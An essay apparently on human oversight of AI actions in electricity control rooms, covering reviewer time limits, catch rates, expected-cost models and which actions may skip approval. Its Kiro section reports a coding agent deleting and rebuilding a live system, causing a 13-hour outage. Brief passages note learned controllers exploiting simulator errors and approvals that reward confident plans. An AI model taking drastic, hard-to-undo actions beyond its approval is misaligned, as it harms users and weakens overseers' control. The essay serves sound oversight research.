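In the face-matching experiment, *a* was 0.923. A reviewer who stopped half of the wrong verdicts could overturn no more than about 4% of the right ones and still break even. Participants' accuracy with advice was between 78% and 80% at every time limit, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict immediately.

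On infrastructure, the two mistakes rarely cost the same. If *H* is the harm from a bad action and *L* the loss from blocking a good one, the condition becomes

*(1 − a) × s × H > a × f × L*

If opening the wrong breaker does 20 times as much harm as failing to open the right one, the same reviewer, stopping half of the wrong proposals, would be worth having as long as she blocked fewer than about 83% of the good ones. This difference in harm is the strongest reason to keep a fallible reviewer, but it weakens during a fast emergency. When a good action is the last chance to prevent a collapse, blocking it may do as much harm as taking a bad one, and the 4% limit then applies again.

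### Why wrong advice gets through

Automation bias and anchoring can lead a reviewer to the same mistake in different ways. A reviewer with automation bias skips checks, while one who anchors thinks about the problem but starts from the suggestion and adjusts away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which people under time pressure stopped adjusting too soon.

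Asking the reviewer to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's should make her less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, but it takes longer. In the timed puzzles, people who answered first took 55 seconds, against 41 for those who saw the advice at once. Answering first also helps some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that some people relied too heavily on the AI throughout the session. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles done against the clock, these people scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The others were about as accurate either way, and answering first only slowed them down.

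Another remedy is to give the reviewer several options instead of a single suggestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, which they then have to compare. The designers' reasoning is sound, but reading several options takes longer than reading one, and only a trial could establish whether operators catch more errors this way.

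Time pressure also narrows what people look at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) covered the X-ray image and gave participants 5 or 10 seconds to uncover it with the mouse, so that the software could record how much of a bag each person had seen before deciding. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which people with an automated aid examined less of the X-ray when they were hurried. A control room can collect similar evidence from its logs. The approval of the operator in the opening example adds almost nothing if she approves the switching without opening the displays for the substation and the repair crew.

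Evidence that an AI agent has made an error may appear several steps before the command under review. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation and no human reviewers took part, so the figures are only suggestive. Even so, a reviewer who reads only the last proposed command will often miss the original error and the evidence against it.

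A reviewer may also have lost track of the system before the proposal arrives. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that maintains operators' skills and knowledge of the plant, yet leaves them the rare, difficult cases. Operators can lose some of that knowledge within one shift. An operator who has switched lines herself all morning knows which ones are out of service, while a colleague who has watched software do it has to work that out before he can judge the next proposal, so his review takes longer.

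Loss of skill takes months or years. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, approvals from tired reviewers will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.

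One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how quickly an operator's judgement would fade. Much of their evidence comes from medicine, writing and programming. Measuring the effect in a control room would require following the same operators over a long period, with and without the software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, which is worth doing in the meantime because operators need to be able to work without it anyway.

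### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Most of these experiments used aids that gave one answer at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an agent that completed whole tasks. Thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it made an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

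Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 undetected errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked properly.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain the misses very well. Often the check could not have exposed the error. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

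People who found the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not set time limits, and people who found the error then had to spend time fixing it, so the gap does not show that another five minutes would have helped the others. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

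Participants seemed to check more carefully for a short time after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 undetected errors that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, reviewers may carefully check the first proposal an AI makes after recovering from an obvious mistake, but check the next one only casually.

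The results apply only partly to infrastructure. These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if it had mattered. Participants could run the code as often as they liked, but an operator can't try out a breaker on the live grid, though they may have a simulator. Approving an action also differs from reading code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) makes this distinction for programmers, because an agent may run a command or install software whose effects never appear in the code it hands over. The paper adds that little is known about whether people who review code carefully are also careful about approving actions.

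The habit of treating a convenient signal as proof probably does transfer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how working developers supervise agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in that study assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. A grid operator has similar signals, such as a clean N-1 study, which is reassuring but only as good as the software's list of lines in service.

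### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

The most direct way to learn what reviewers catch is to give them recommendations that are known to be wrong. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and recording whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI agents and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. For emergency review, a designer should repeat the test at several time limits and calculate

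*catch rate at limit t = planted errors rejected within t ÷ planted errors shown with limit t*

Suppose the utility from the previous section runs simulator exercises with 50 wrong and 50 sound proposals at each time limit. These results are invented:

| Minutes allowed | Wrong: rejected | Wrong: approved | Wrong: undecided | Sound: approved in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 (22%) | 8 | 31 | 17 (34%) |
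| 10 | 31 (62%) | 9 | 10 | 36 (72%) |
| 20 | 44 (88%) | 5 | 1 | 46 (92%) |

The undecided cases matter because their effect depends on the type of review. At 5 minutes, 8 of the 50 wrong actions would take effect under prior approval, compared with 39 under a veto window. But prior approval would also delay 33 of the 50 sound actions until it was too late. The last column is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

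The choice of errors can change the result more than the time limit does. In the coding study, the share of errors that people resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes that the AI system makes, and the utility should report the catch rate for each kind. The set should include a proposal based on ten-minute-old data, one that would energise a line where a crew is working, and one that later events have made obsolete, like the proposal in the opening example.

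Reviewers who expect traps look harder. After Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how they had done on their first three solutions, the share of undetected errors that they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said that the feedback had made them suspect a trap. An exercise in which half of the proposals are wrong, like the invented one above, will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A more realistic exercise would spread the same 50 errors among many more sound proposals, but it would take longer to run. Hua and colleagues kept their simulated system about as accurate as real ones and ended up with too few errors to settle their question.

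Planted errors should be used only in a simulator, or in a copy of the control system that cannot send commands, because some reviewers will approve them. Managers should be careful about using the scores to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to improve their scores.

Small samples leave a lot of doubt. For the 44 rejections out of 50 in the last row, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%, assuming each proposal is an independent test. If five operators produced all 50 results, the uncertainty is larger, because one careless reviewer can account for most of the misses. The utility would also have to repeat the exercise after a major software update, since a new version of the AI may make mistakes that its reviewers have not learned to look for.

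## Deciding which actions may run without prior approval

Once a utility has timed its reviewers and counted the errors they catch, it can decide which of an AI system's actions need a person's agreement first. It has to describe each action narrowly and decide about each one separately. Permission to "restore supply", for example, would cover both harmless switching and energising a line where a crew is working. A narrower permission, such as "open the two switches around a faulted section", covers one action that an engineer can test.

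### A procedure for sorting actions

Before any emergency, the designer should write down five things about each action:

1. **Cost of delay.** Find the latest useful decision and the share of reviews that would miss it, then estimate the harm if nothing happens.
2. **Cost of a wrong action.** Estimate the harm if the AI responds to a false alarm or chooses the wrong equipment. If somebody could die, no average will settle the matter, and the action needs a separate safeguard such as a physical lock.
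3. **Reversibility.** Measure how long it takes to restore the earlier state with the staff and communications that an emergency would leave. If the harm would arrive sooner than that, treat the action as irreversible.
4. **Reach.** Count the customers, sites and neighbouring operators that one command can affect. If the same software runs at twenty sites and watches the same signal, count all twenty.
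5. **Testing of the trigger.** Count how often engineers have tested the condition that sets off the action, how often it gave the wrong result, and how many of the tests resembled an emergency.

An action can run without prior approval if a mistake would do little harm, stay local and be quick to reverse, and if the action's trigger has been reliable in the past. If delay would do serious harm but the action doesn't meet one of these conditions, the designer should try limiting the action, perhaps by capping the megawatts or confining it to one substation, and then reassess it. The classifications below are illustrative.

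| Action | If nobody acts in time | If the action is wrong | Time to undo | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a faulted line | Damaged equipment within a second | One line is out | Minutes | No approval |
| Software isolates a faulted feeder section | A longer local outage | More customers on that feeder lose power | Minutes | No approval, then after-the-fact review |
| A learned system sheds 200 MW as voltage falls | Possible collapse | Well over 100,000 homes lose power | Minutes to hours | Only within fixed limits |
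| An AI system energises a line under repair | An overload continues | A worker may die | Never | Prior approval and a physical lock |
| An agent deletes and rebuilds a cloud system | An outage continues | A longer outage, perhaps lost data | Hours or never | Prior approval |

A trigger that has worked in all of *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. One that has handled thirty storms without a mistake might therefore still fail in one storm out of ten. Simulations can supply many more tests, but only of conditions that the simulator reproduces.

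### Comparing a person with automation

The five answers often conflict, and then some arithmetic helps. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion based on expected value. The designer needs the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the automation each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, the average cost of relying on either one is

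*p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F*

where *p* is the probability that a failure is real, *m* the share of real failures missed, *M* the cost of a miss, *f* the share of harmless events that cause a false alarm, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The designer works this out for the person and for the automation, and picks the cheaper.

Suppose that 1 in 100 unusual readings comes from a real fault. The automation misses 1% of faults and reacts to 2% of harmless readings, while a hurried person misses 20% and reacts to 0.5%. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10, the automation causes an average of 0.21 units per reading and the person 0.25. Doubling the harm of a false alarm reverses the result, to 0.41 for the automation and 0.30 for the person. The person then does less harm despite missing twenty times as many faults, because faults are rare and the automation raises four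 times as many false alarms.

### An invented example with a clock

That comparison is between a person working alone and automation working alone, whereas in a review the person checks the automation's proposal and may run out of time.

Suppose an AI system proposes emergency actions and is right 90% of the time. In the other 10%, there is no emergency and the right choice is to do nothing. A missed emergency causes 100 units of harm, and a wrong action causes 500. Given enough time, a reviewer blocks 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. If the reviewer runs out of time, the action does not run.

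Acting at once costs 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average. A completed review costs 14.5, of which 10 comes from wrong actions that the reviewer lets through (0.1 × 0.2 × 500) and 4.5 from right ones that she refuses (0.9 × 0.05 × 100). A review that runs out of time costs 90, because nine in ten of the emergencies were real. If *q* is the share of reviews that run out of time, prior approval costs

*14.5 × (1 − q) + 90 × q*

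The reviewers at the hypothetical utility ran out of time in 20% of cases when they had ten minutes and in 62% when they had five. The last column of the table shows the cost of using a veto window instead.

| Reviews out of time | Act at once | Prior approval | Veto window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 30 | 22 |
| 47% | 50 | 50 | 31 |
| 62% | 50 | 61 | 37 |

With ten minutes for review, prior approval is much better than acting at once. With five minutes it is worse, and the two are equal when about 47% of reviews run out of time. The veto window is better than both because the AI acts when a review is late, which reduces the average loss in those cases from 90 to 50. That advantage would disappear if a wrong action caused a loss of more than 900, since doing nothing would then be better on average than letting the AI act. The figures in the veto column also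 depend on the action working as well at the end of the window as at the start, which is doubtful on a grid where lines are failing.

If a wrong action causes a loss of only 20, acting at once has an expected loss of 2. Review has an expected loss of 4.9 even if it never runs late, mostly because the reviewer rejects some correct actions, so acting at once is better whatever the deadline.

These results depend heavily on the AI's error rate. When 62% of reviews run out of time, acting at once costs less than prior approval if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but more if it is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Measuring an error rate to within two percentage points takes nearly 900 independent tests. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time in ordinary storms might also be wrong 30% of the time in a storm unlike any in its training data. Acting at once would then cost 150, compared with 56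 for prior approval.

The model assumes that every wrong proposal is a false alarm, but an AI may also choose the wrong remedy for a real emergency, which does harm without preventing any. It also assumes that the reviewer's catch rate is always 80%, although a case that is hard for the AI will often be hard for her too. Few regulators would treat a small chance of a ruinous blackout as equal to a steady run of minor outages, but comparing averages can make them count the same.

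The model also doesn't account for who bears the harm. RAND gives the example of an AI system that diverts energy from older, less efficient homes because this improves the grid's performance. That action could easily be approved using an expected-cost table. Someone has to decide beforehand which customers the software may disconnect, and that is partly a political choice.

### Shifting authority as time runs out

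Many engineers hold that a person should always have the final say over automation. Inagaki (2003) argued in *Adaptive Automation* that designers have to test this principle quantitatively. He used a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. The principle allows nothing above level 5, at which the computer acts only with prior approval. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person.

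Inagaki's main example was an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should brake, and above it she should take off and make an emergency landing. She has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. In his mathematical model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions cause losses that depend on the circumstances. He looked for the division of authority with the lowest expected loss once an alert had sounded.

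According to the model, the pilot should have authority while the aircraft is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

A grid operator could apply the same idea by requiring approval while several minutes remain and letting the software act without it once there is too little time for a review. This is an extrapolation, because a takeoff has one well-defined decision speed, but operators in the Spanish control room in April 2025 could not have calculated their deadline.

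One alternative is to keep the person in charge and give her better displays. Inagaki suggested showing pilots "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because an engine failure calls for aborting the takeoff before V1, the decision speed, and continuing it after. But in experiments he ran with colleagues, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could shift between person and computer.

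Other evidence is mixed. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated a nuclear plant's emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, the veto window, gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. No real operators took part. In laboratory studies that Inagaki reviewed, automation that started by itself worked better when workload rose abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch automation on when they should have. Another study found that automation that started by itself slightly worsened performance.

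Shifting authority can also confuse people. Inagaki describes an operator who is surprised by the automation's behaviour because she believes one condition holds when a slightly different one has triggered it. A control room that hands authority to software at a deadline should therefore show the time left and who has authority, and operators should practise the handover.

### Warning a person or acting for them

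Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked through a similar choice for cars. A computer judges that the car ahead is braking hard and that the driver has not responded, so it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Its chance of preventing the accident is

*automatic braking: P(danger recognised) × P(lack of braking recognised)*

*warning: the same product × P(driver responds properly in time)*

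The extra factor can't exceed 1, so a warning never prevents more accidents than automatic braking. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of failures to brake, automatic braking works 93% of the time. If 70% of drivers respond in time, a warning works 65% of the time. (These percentages are invented.)

A false warning from a car's computer is irritating, but needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could make fewer false alarms by waiting for more data. Waiting is a poor choice for warnings, though, because it leaves the driver less time to react. Similarly, if engineers delay a control-room alarm until they are sure of the fault, the operator may have too little time to act on it.

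People may more readily accept a computer that acts when they have failed to act than one that blocks what they are doing. In driving-simulator experiments with a computer that made no errors, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people dislike being stopped from doing what they want, and propose a softer version that stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver turn it anyway. Operators might similarly accept software that opens a breaker they failed to open and resent software that refuses their commands, though experiments on car drivers are weak evidence for that. In an earlier paper, *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered such shifts of authority necessary for safety but said it was not obvious that people would accept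 them.

### Relays and earthquake warnings

Protection relays have acted without approval for about a century, and they do well on most of the five points. Delay can destroy equipment, engineers can test the trigger on a bench, and an operator can usually close the breaker again within minutes. The grid can tolerate a mistaken trip because the N-1 rule requires it to withstand the loss of any single component.

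That last protection weakens when the grid has already lost lines. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected the Sammis–Star transmission line, which had no fault, because its overload and low voltage produced readings similar to those of a distant short circuit. The loss of the line helped turn a local problem into a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An action that qualifies to run without prior approval on an ordinary day may therefore not qualify when the grid is under stress, so the designer should sort it for both conditions.

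Earthquake warnings for trains are an even clearer case for automatic action, because the few seconds available are too short for human approval to be useful. An earthquake sends out fast waves that do little damage, followed by slower ones that shake the ground hard. At typical speeds of 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, the strong shaking reaches a place 60 kilometres away about seven seconds after the first waves. On Japan's high-speed railways, seismometers cut the power to the overhead lines, which makes the trains brake. During the great earthquake of March 2011, no high-speed train carrying passengers derailed, although an empty one on a test run did.

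The earthquake warning system gives the least warning in the places where the shaking is strongest. In 2004, an earthquake close to the line in Niigata derailed a high-speed train because the damaging waves arrived almost immediately after the weaker waves that trigger the warning.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the BART railway automatically slows its trains when it receives a warning from ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system. In December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada. Slowing for a false warning delays a train by a few minutes, so the railway can accept quite a high rate of false alarms, but a utility that disconnected a city on the same signal could not. A similar trade-off applies to security software that isolates an infected computer, though an attacker may also trigger that software deliberately.

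### Learned emergency control

Learned systems could act as quickly as relays while adapting to conditions that a fixed rule ignores. Researchers at PNNL have worked on such systems using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the best score.

A short circuit lasting a fraction of a second can lower the voltage enough to stall air-conditioner motors, which then draw heavy current and hold the voltage down. Conventional relays disconnect set amounts of load if voltage stays below a threshold for too long. In 2020, Qiuhua Huang and colleagues at PNNL described software that monitors voltages during the event and decides where and when to disconnect load. Its score fell if voltage recovered too slowly or if it disconnected too many customers. It performed well in simulations of a standard test grid with 39 connection points.

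Huang's team argued, fairly, that existing schemes suit a changing grid poorly because engineers design them around a worst case or a few typical ones. But the team's results come from a simulator, and a learned controller can exploit the simulator's errors without anyone noticing. Air conditioner motors are a particular worry because utilities don't know exactly how many are running on each feeder or how they will respond to a voltage dip.

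*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) sets conditions that a new tool must meet before staff will accept it. These include accuracy, resolving a problem without ambiguity, and letting people take manual control if the tool malfunctions. Manual control is of little use against a mistake that takes half a second, because the controller's first wrong action will take effect before the operator can switch it off. The operator can only keep it from acting in the next event.

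A cautious design would therefore put the learned controller inside fixed limits. Separate equipment could block load shedding unless voltage had fallen below a threshold, cap the megawatts shed, and exclude hospitals. Engineers can test those limits much as they test a relay, even if they cannot explain each choice the controller makes within them. Before connecting the controller to any breakers, the utility could run it alongside the existing relays for several years and compare its choices with theirs. But a few dozen real events would not prove it reliable under the 3/*n* rule.

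### Rules set beforehand and cases nobody foresaw

The strongest argument for leaving people out of the fast phase is that they can exercise better judgement earlier, when they set the rules. An engineer with a month can study a thousand simulated faults, ask colleagues to look for mistakes and test the equipment, while an operator with 40 seconds can only react to her screen. A late intervention may also interfere with a scheme that other operators are relying on.

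An argument against relying on preset rules is that they cover only the situations their designers imagined. The best recent evidence is the Iberian blackout, where load shedding worked as designed but made the high voltage worse. The relay on the Sammis–Star line also responded correctly to its readings, but it disconnected a line that the grid as a whole needed.

Neither case shows that a person could have stepped in at the last moment, and the Iberian collapse was too fast for any human review. Unforeseen cases are a better argument for checking the rule's assumptions earlier in the day, when operators can see that conditions have become unusual.

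On some power grids, engineers build remedial action schemes that disconnect generators or customers automatically if a particular line fails. Operators arm some of these schemes only when power flows make them necessary. An operator could likewise authorize an AI system to act for the next hour after checking that the grid resembles the conditions in which engineers tested the system. She would agree in advance that the action suits current conditions, but would not approve each use. This works only if someone has listed the conditions to check, and the list may omit a danger that nobody foresaw.

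### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT). It is advisory and separate from any legal duty of oversight.

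The firmest warning in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing an explosion or a flood. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. This makes a trigger that relies on a language model hard to test, because it could pass once and then fail on identical readings.

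The guidance is less strict about other AI. It describes small predictive models that already run on local industrial controllers, for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. But it tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement.

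When deciding which actions may run without prior approval, operators should know the conditions in which a system fails and compare its false alarms with the number of real events. They should test the system away from live equipment first, then with real hardware attached, before moving it to production. They should set thresholds for going back to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.

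The agencies recognise that AI may be too slow for some control tasks, but they do not discuss in detail what to do when a human is too slow. The word "limit" in their guidance allows exceptions, and operators still have to decide which actions qualify. Requiring human approval for every action would add a meaningless click to any action that has to happen within a second. The guidance is more useful if operators read it as requiring strong evidence for each exception, and as almost never allowing a language model to make a safety decision.

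### Several operators with AI

An action that passes the procedure for one operator may still cause problems when many operators automate. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines this by modelling an electricity grid as a game. Some operators choose how much power to generate, and others choose how much to take for their customers. Each operator tries to improve its own result, but all incur a heavy penalty if supply and demand differ.

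In each round, one randomly chosen operator can change its setting, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. Operators with AI can consider every possible setting, while the others consider only settings close to their current one. All operators usually choose settings with high payoffs but occasionally pick a bad one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at each of several adoption levels, from one to twelve AI-equipped operators of each type.

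With few AI-equipped operators, the total benefit rose steadily towards its maximum. With ten or twelve of each type, the grid reached the maximum faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse state. In the basic version of the game, no run that settled in that state recovered.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of options that AI-equipped operators had. With so many options, an operator could make a very large mistake, and the next operator often could not compensate. Operators without AI seem to have steadied the grid because their mistakes were small. This explanation fits the simulations better than RAND's own summary, which attributes the decline to confusion among the operators without AI. Giving AI-equipped operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option did not produce the same decline.

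Designers have a reason to limit how far one unreviewed action can move the grid. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI-equipped operators to settings near their current one, the simulations settled into a stable state, but the total benefit was lower than with a few unrestricted AI users.

The evidence is thin. The working paper has not gone through formal peer review, it tests one algorithm, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. The game also does not include voltage collapse or any other emergency. The evidence is enough to justify testing neighbouring operators' systems together, but it does not show how many AI-equipped operators are too many.

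### Amazon's Kiro coding agent

A reported failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows why the time needed to undo an action matters. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025. The agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

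Amazon disputed the explanation. It said the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said the event was very limited and affected one service, a tool for examining cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon has since introduced safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

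The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and Amazon has an interest in protecting its products, so the public evidence doesn't settle how much the agent's judgement contributed. But the two versions are compatible, because an agent can choose a drastic repair and a badly configured role can let it carry the repair out. The case also comes from software maintenance, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone was under time pressure.

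Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to fix a cloud system when engineers have a complete, tested template and the data are stored elsewhere. The service did come back, so the deletion was not strictly irreversible, but when a repair takes 13 hours, the deletion is in effect irreversible for anyone who needs the system that afternoon. Before approving a rebuild, a reviewer should ask for the measured time of the last successful one and whether the old environment can stay in place until the new one works.

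Amazon's own account also shows that an organisation can require approval without enforcing it. Kiro was set by default to ask before acting, but the engineer's role had permissions broad enough for the change to go through. If an action fails the sorting procedure, the access system should block it until a second person approves it, whatever the agent's settings are.

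## Gaining time for a human decision

The invented utility's reviewers missed the deadline in 62% of reviews when they had 5 minutes, but in only 2% when they had 20. Training is unlikely to make anyone four times as fast, so it is often easier to give reviewers the extra 15 minutes. A designer can have the AI raise the alarm sooner, slow the failure with a limited intervention, or build equipment that stays safe for a while without human action.

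### A competition for early warnings

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition of the same name that researchers from the French grid operator RTE and several other institutions ran in the summer of 2021. They expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted agents that could tell an operator when to take over. About 100 participants built agents to run a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. The agents could switch lines, rearrange substations and change generators' output. A simulated opponent knocked out a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If any customers lost power, the agent failed that week.

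When an agent had little confidence in its own actions, it was supposed to raise an alarm and name which of three areas the trouble would start in. An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers thought a warning in the last ten minutes would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough.

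An agent could satisfy that rule by raising alarms all day, so the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" to represent the operator's patience. Each alarm took 1 point from the budget, which recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before raising another alarm.

An agent scored 100 for a week without a blackout and −200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. If a valid alarm came *m* minutes before the blackout, the score was

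*100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F*

where *F* was 1 if the agent had named the right area and 0.67 if it had not. An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the right area would score 60. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each kept the power on in 16 of the 24 weeks. Of the eight weeks each agent lost, the winner gave a valid alarm in five and the runner-up in four. In six of the seven remaining cases, the alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had knocked out a high-voltage line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before.

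The agents were much worse at predicting where the trouble would start. If the fraction in the formula is squared, which fits the published scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area. Some of the good timing was also luck. Marot and colleagues note that in two of the weeks, both agents would probably have sent another alarm later if they had had any budget left.

In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded, and attached it to two different agents. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a capable agent. When the researchers added a check on what would happen if another line failed, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the ordinary overloads, so the rule uses up the budget on alarms about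 problems that the agent is about to fix. The failures that remain are more complicated and harder to predict. As agents improve, operators may therefore have fewer failures to deal with but less warning of each one.

Other researchers have tried learned predictors instead of rules. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna and Hassouna (2024) sorted the failures of simulated grid agents into five types and trained a model to predict them. The model was 82% accurate overall and correctly told survival from failure in 87% of cases. Those figures combine missed failures with false warnings. A designer would need to know the rate of each and how early the warnings came.

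The competition had no human operators, so it tested whether software can give a warning but not whether anyone could use it. The ten-minute cutoff was also a guess at how long people need. The invented utility's reviewers finish 80% of their reviews within ten minutes, so a late alarm would usually still help them. A real utility should set the alarm window from its own measured review times.

### What AI4REALNET has added with real operators

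AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's. The project has shown AI tools to working operators, which the competition did not do.

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators more time to decide by forecasting overloads and suggesting remedies up to 24 hours ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested it individually with all eight senior operators who use it, giving each 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, the other four asked for some assistance, and nobody failed a task. Three of the eight also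 rated the tool, giving it 92 out of 100 for usability and reporting almost no workload. The researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results on the tasks, so the ratings may be too favorable.

The study leaves out conditions that are important for emergency review. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that more stressful situations might give different results, and that they never showed operators a case in which the AI's suggestions were poor. The study shows that experienced operators can navigate the tool, which is necessary, but not that they would catch its mistakes in a storm.

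An early warning is less certain than a late one. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud while they worked. It found that their decisions depended heavily on both the time left and the reliability of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the weather forecasts disagree. By the time they know what the problem is, they are close to real time and have to hurry.

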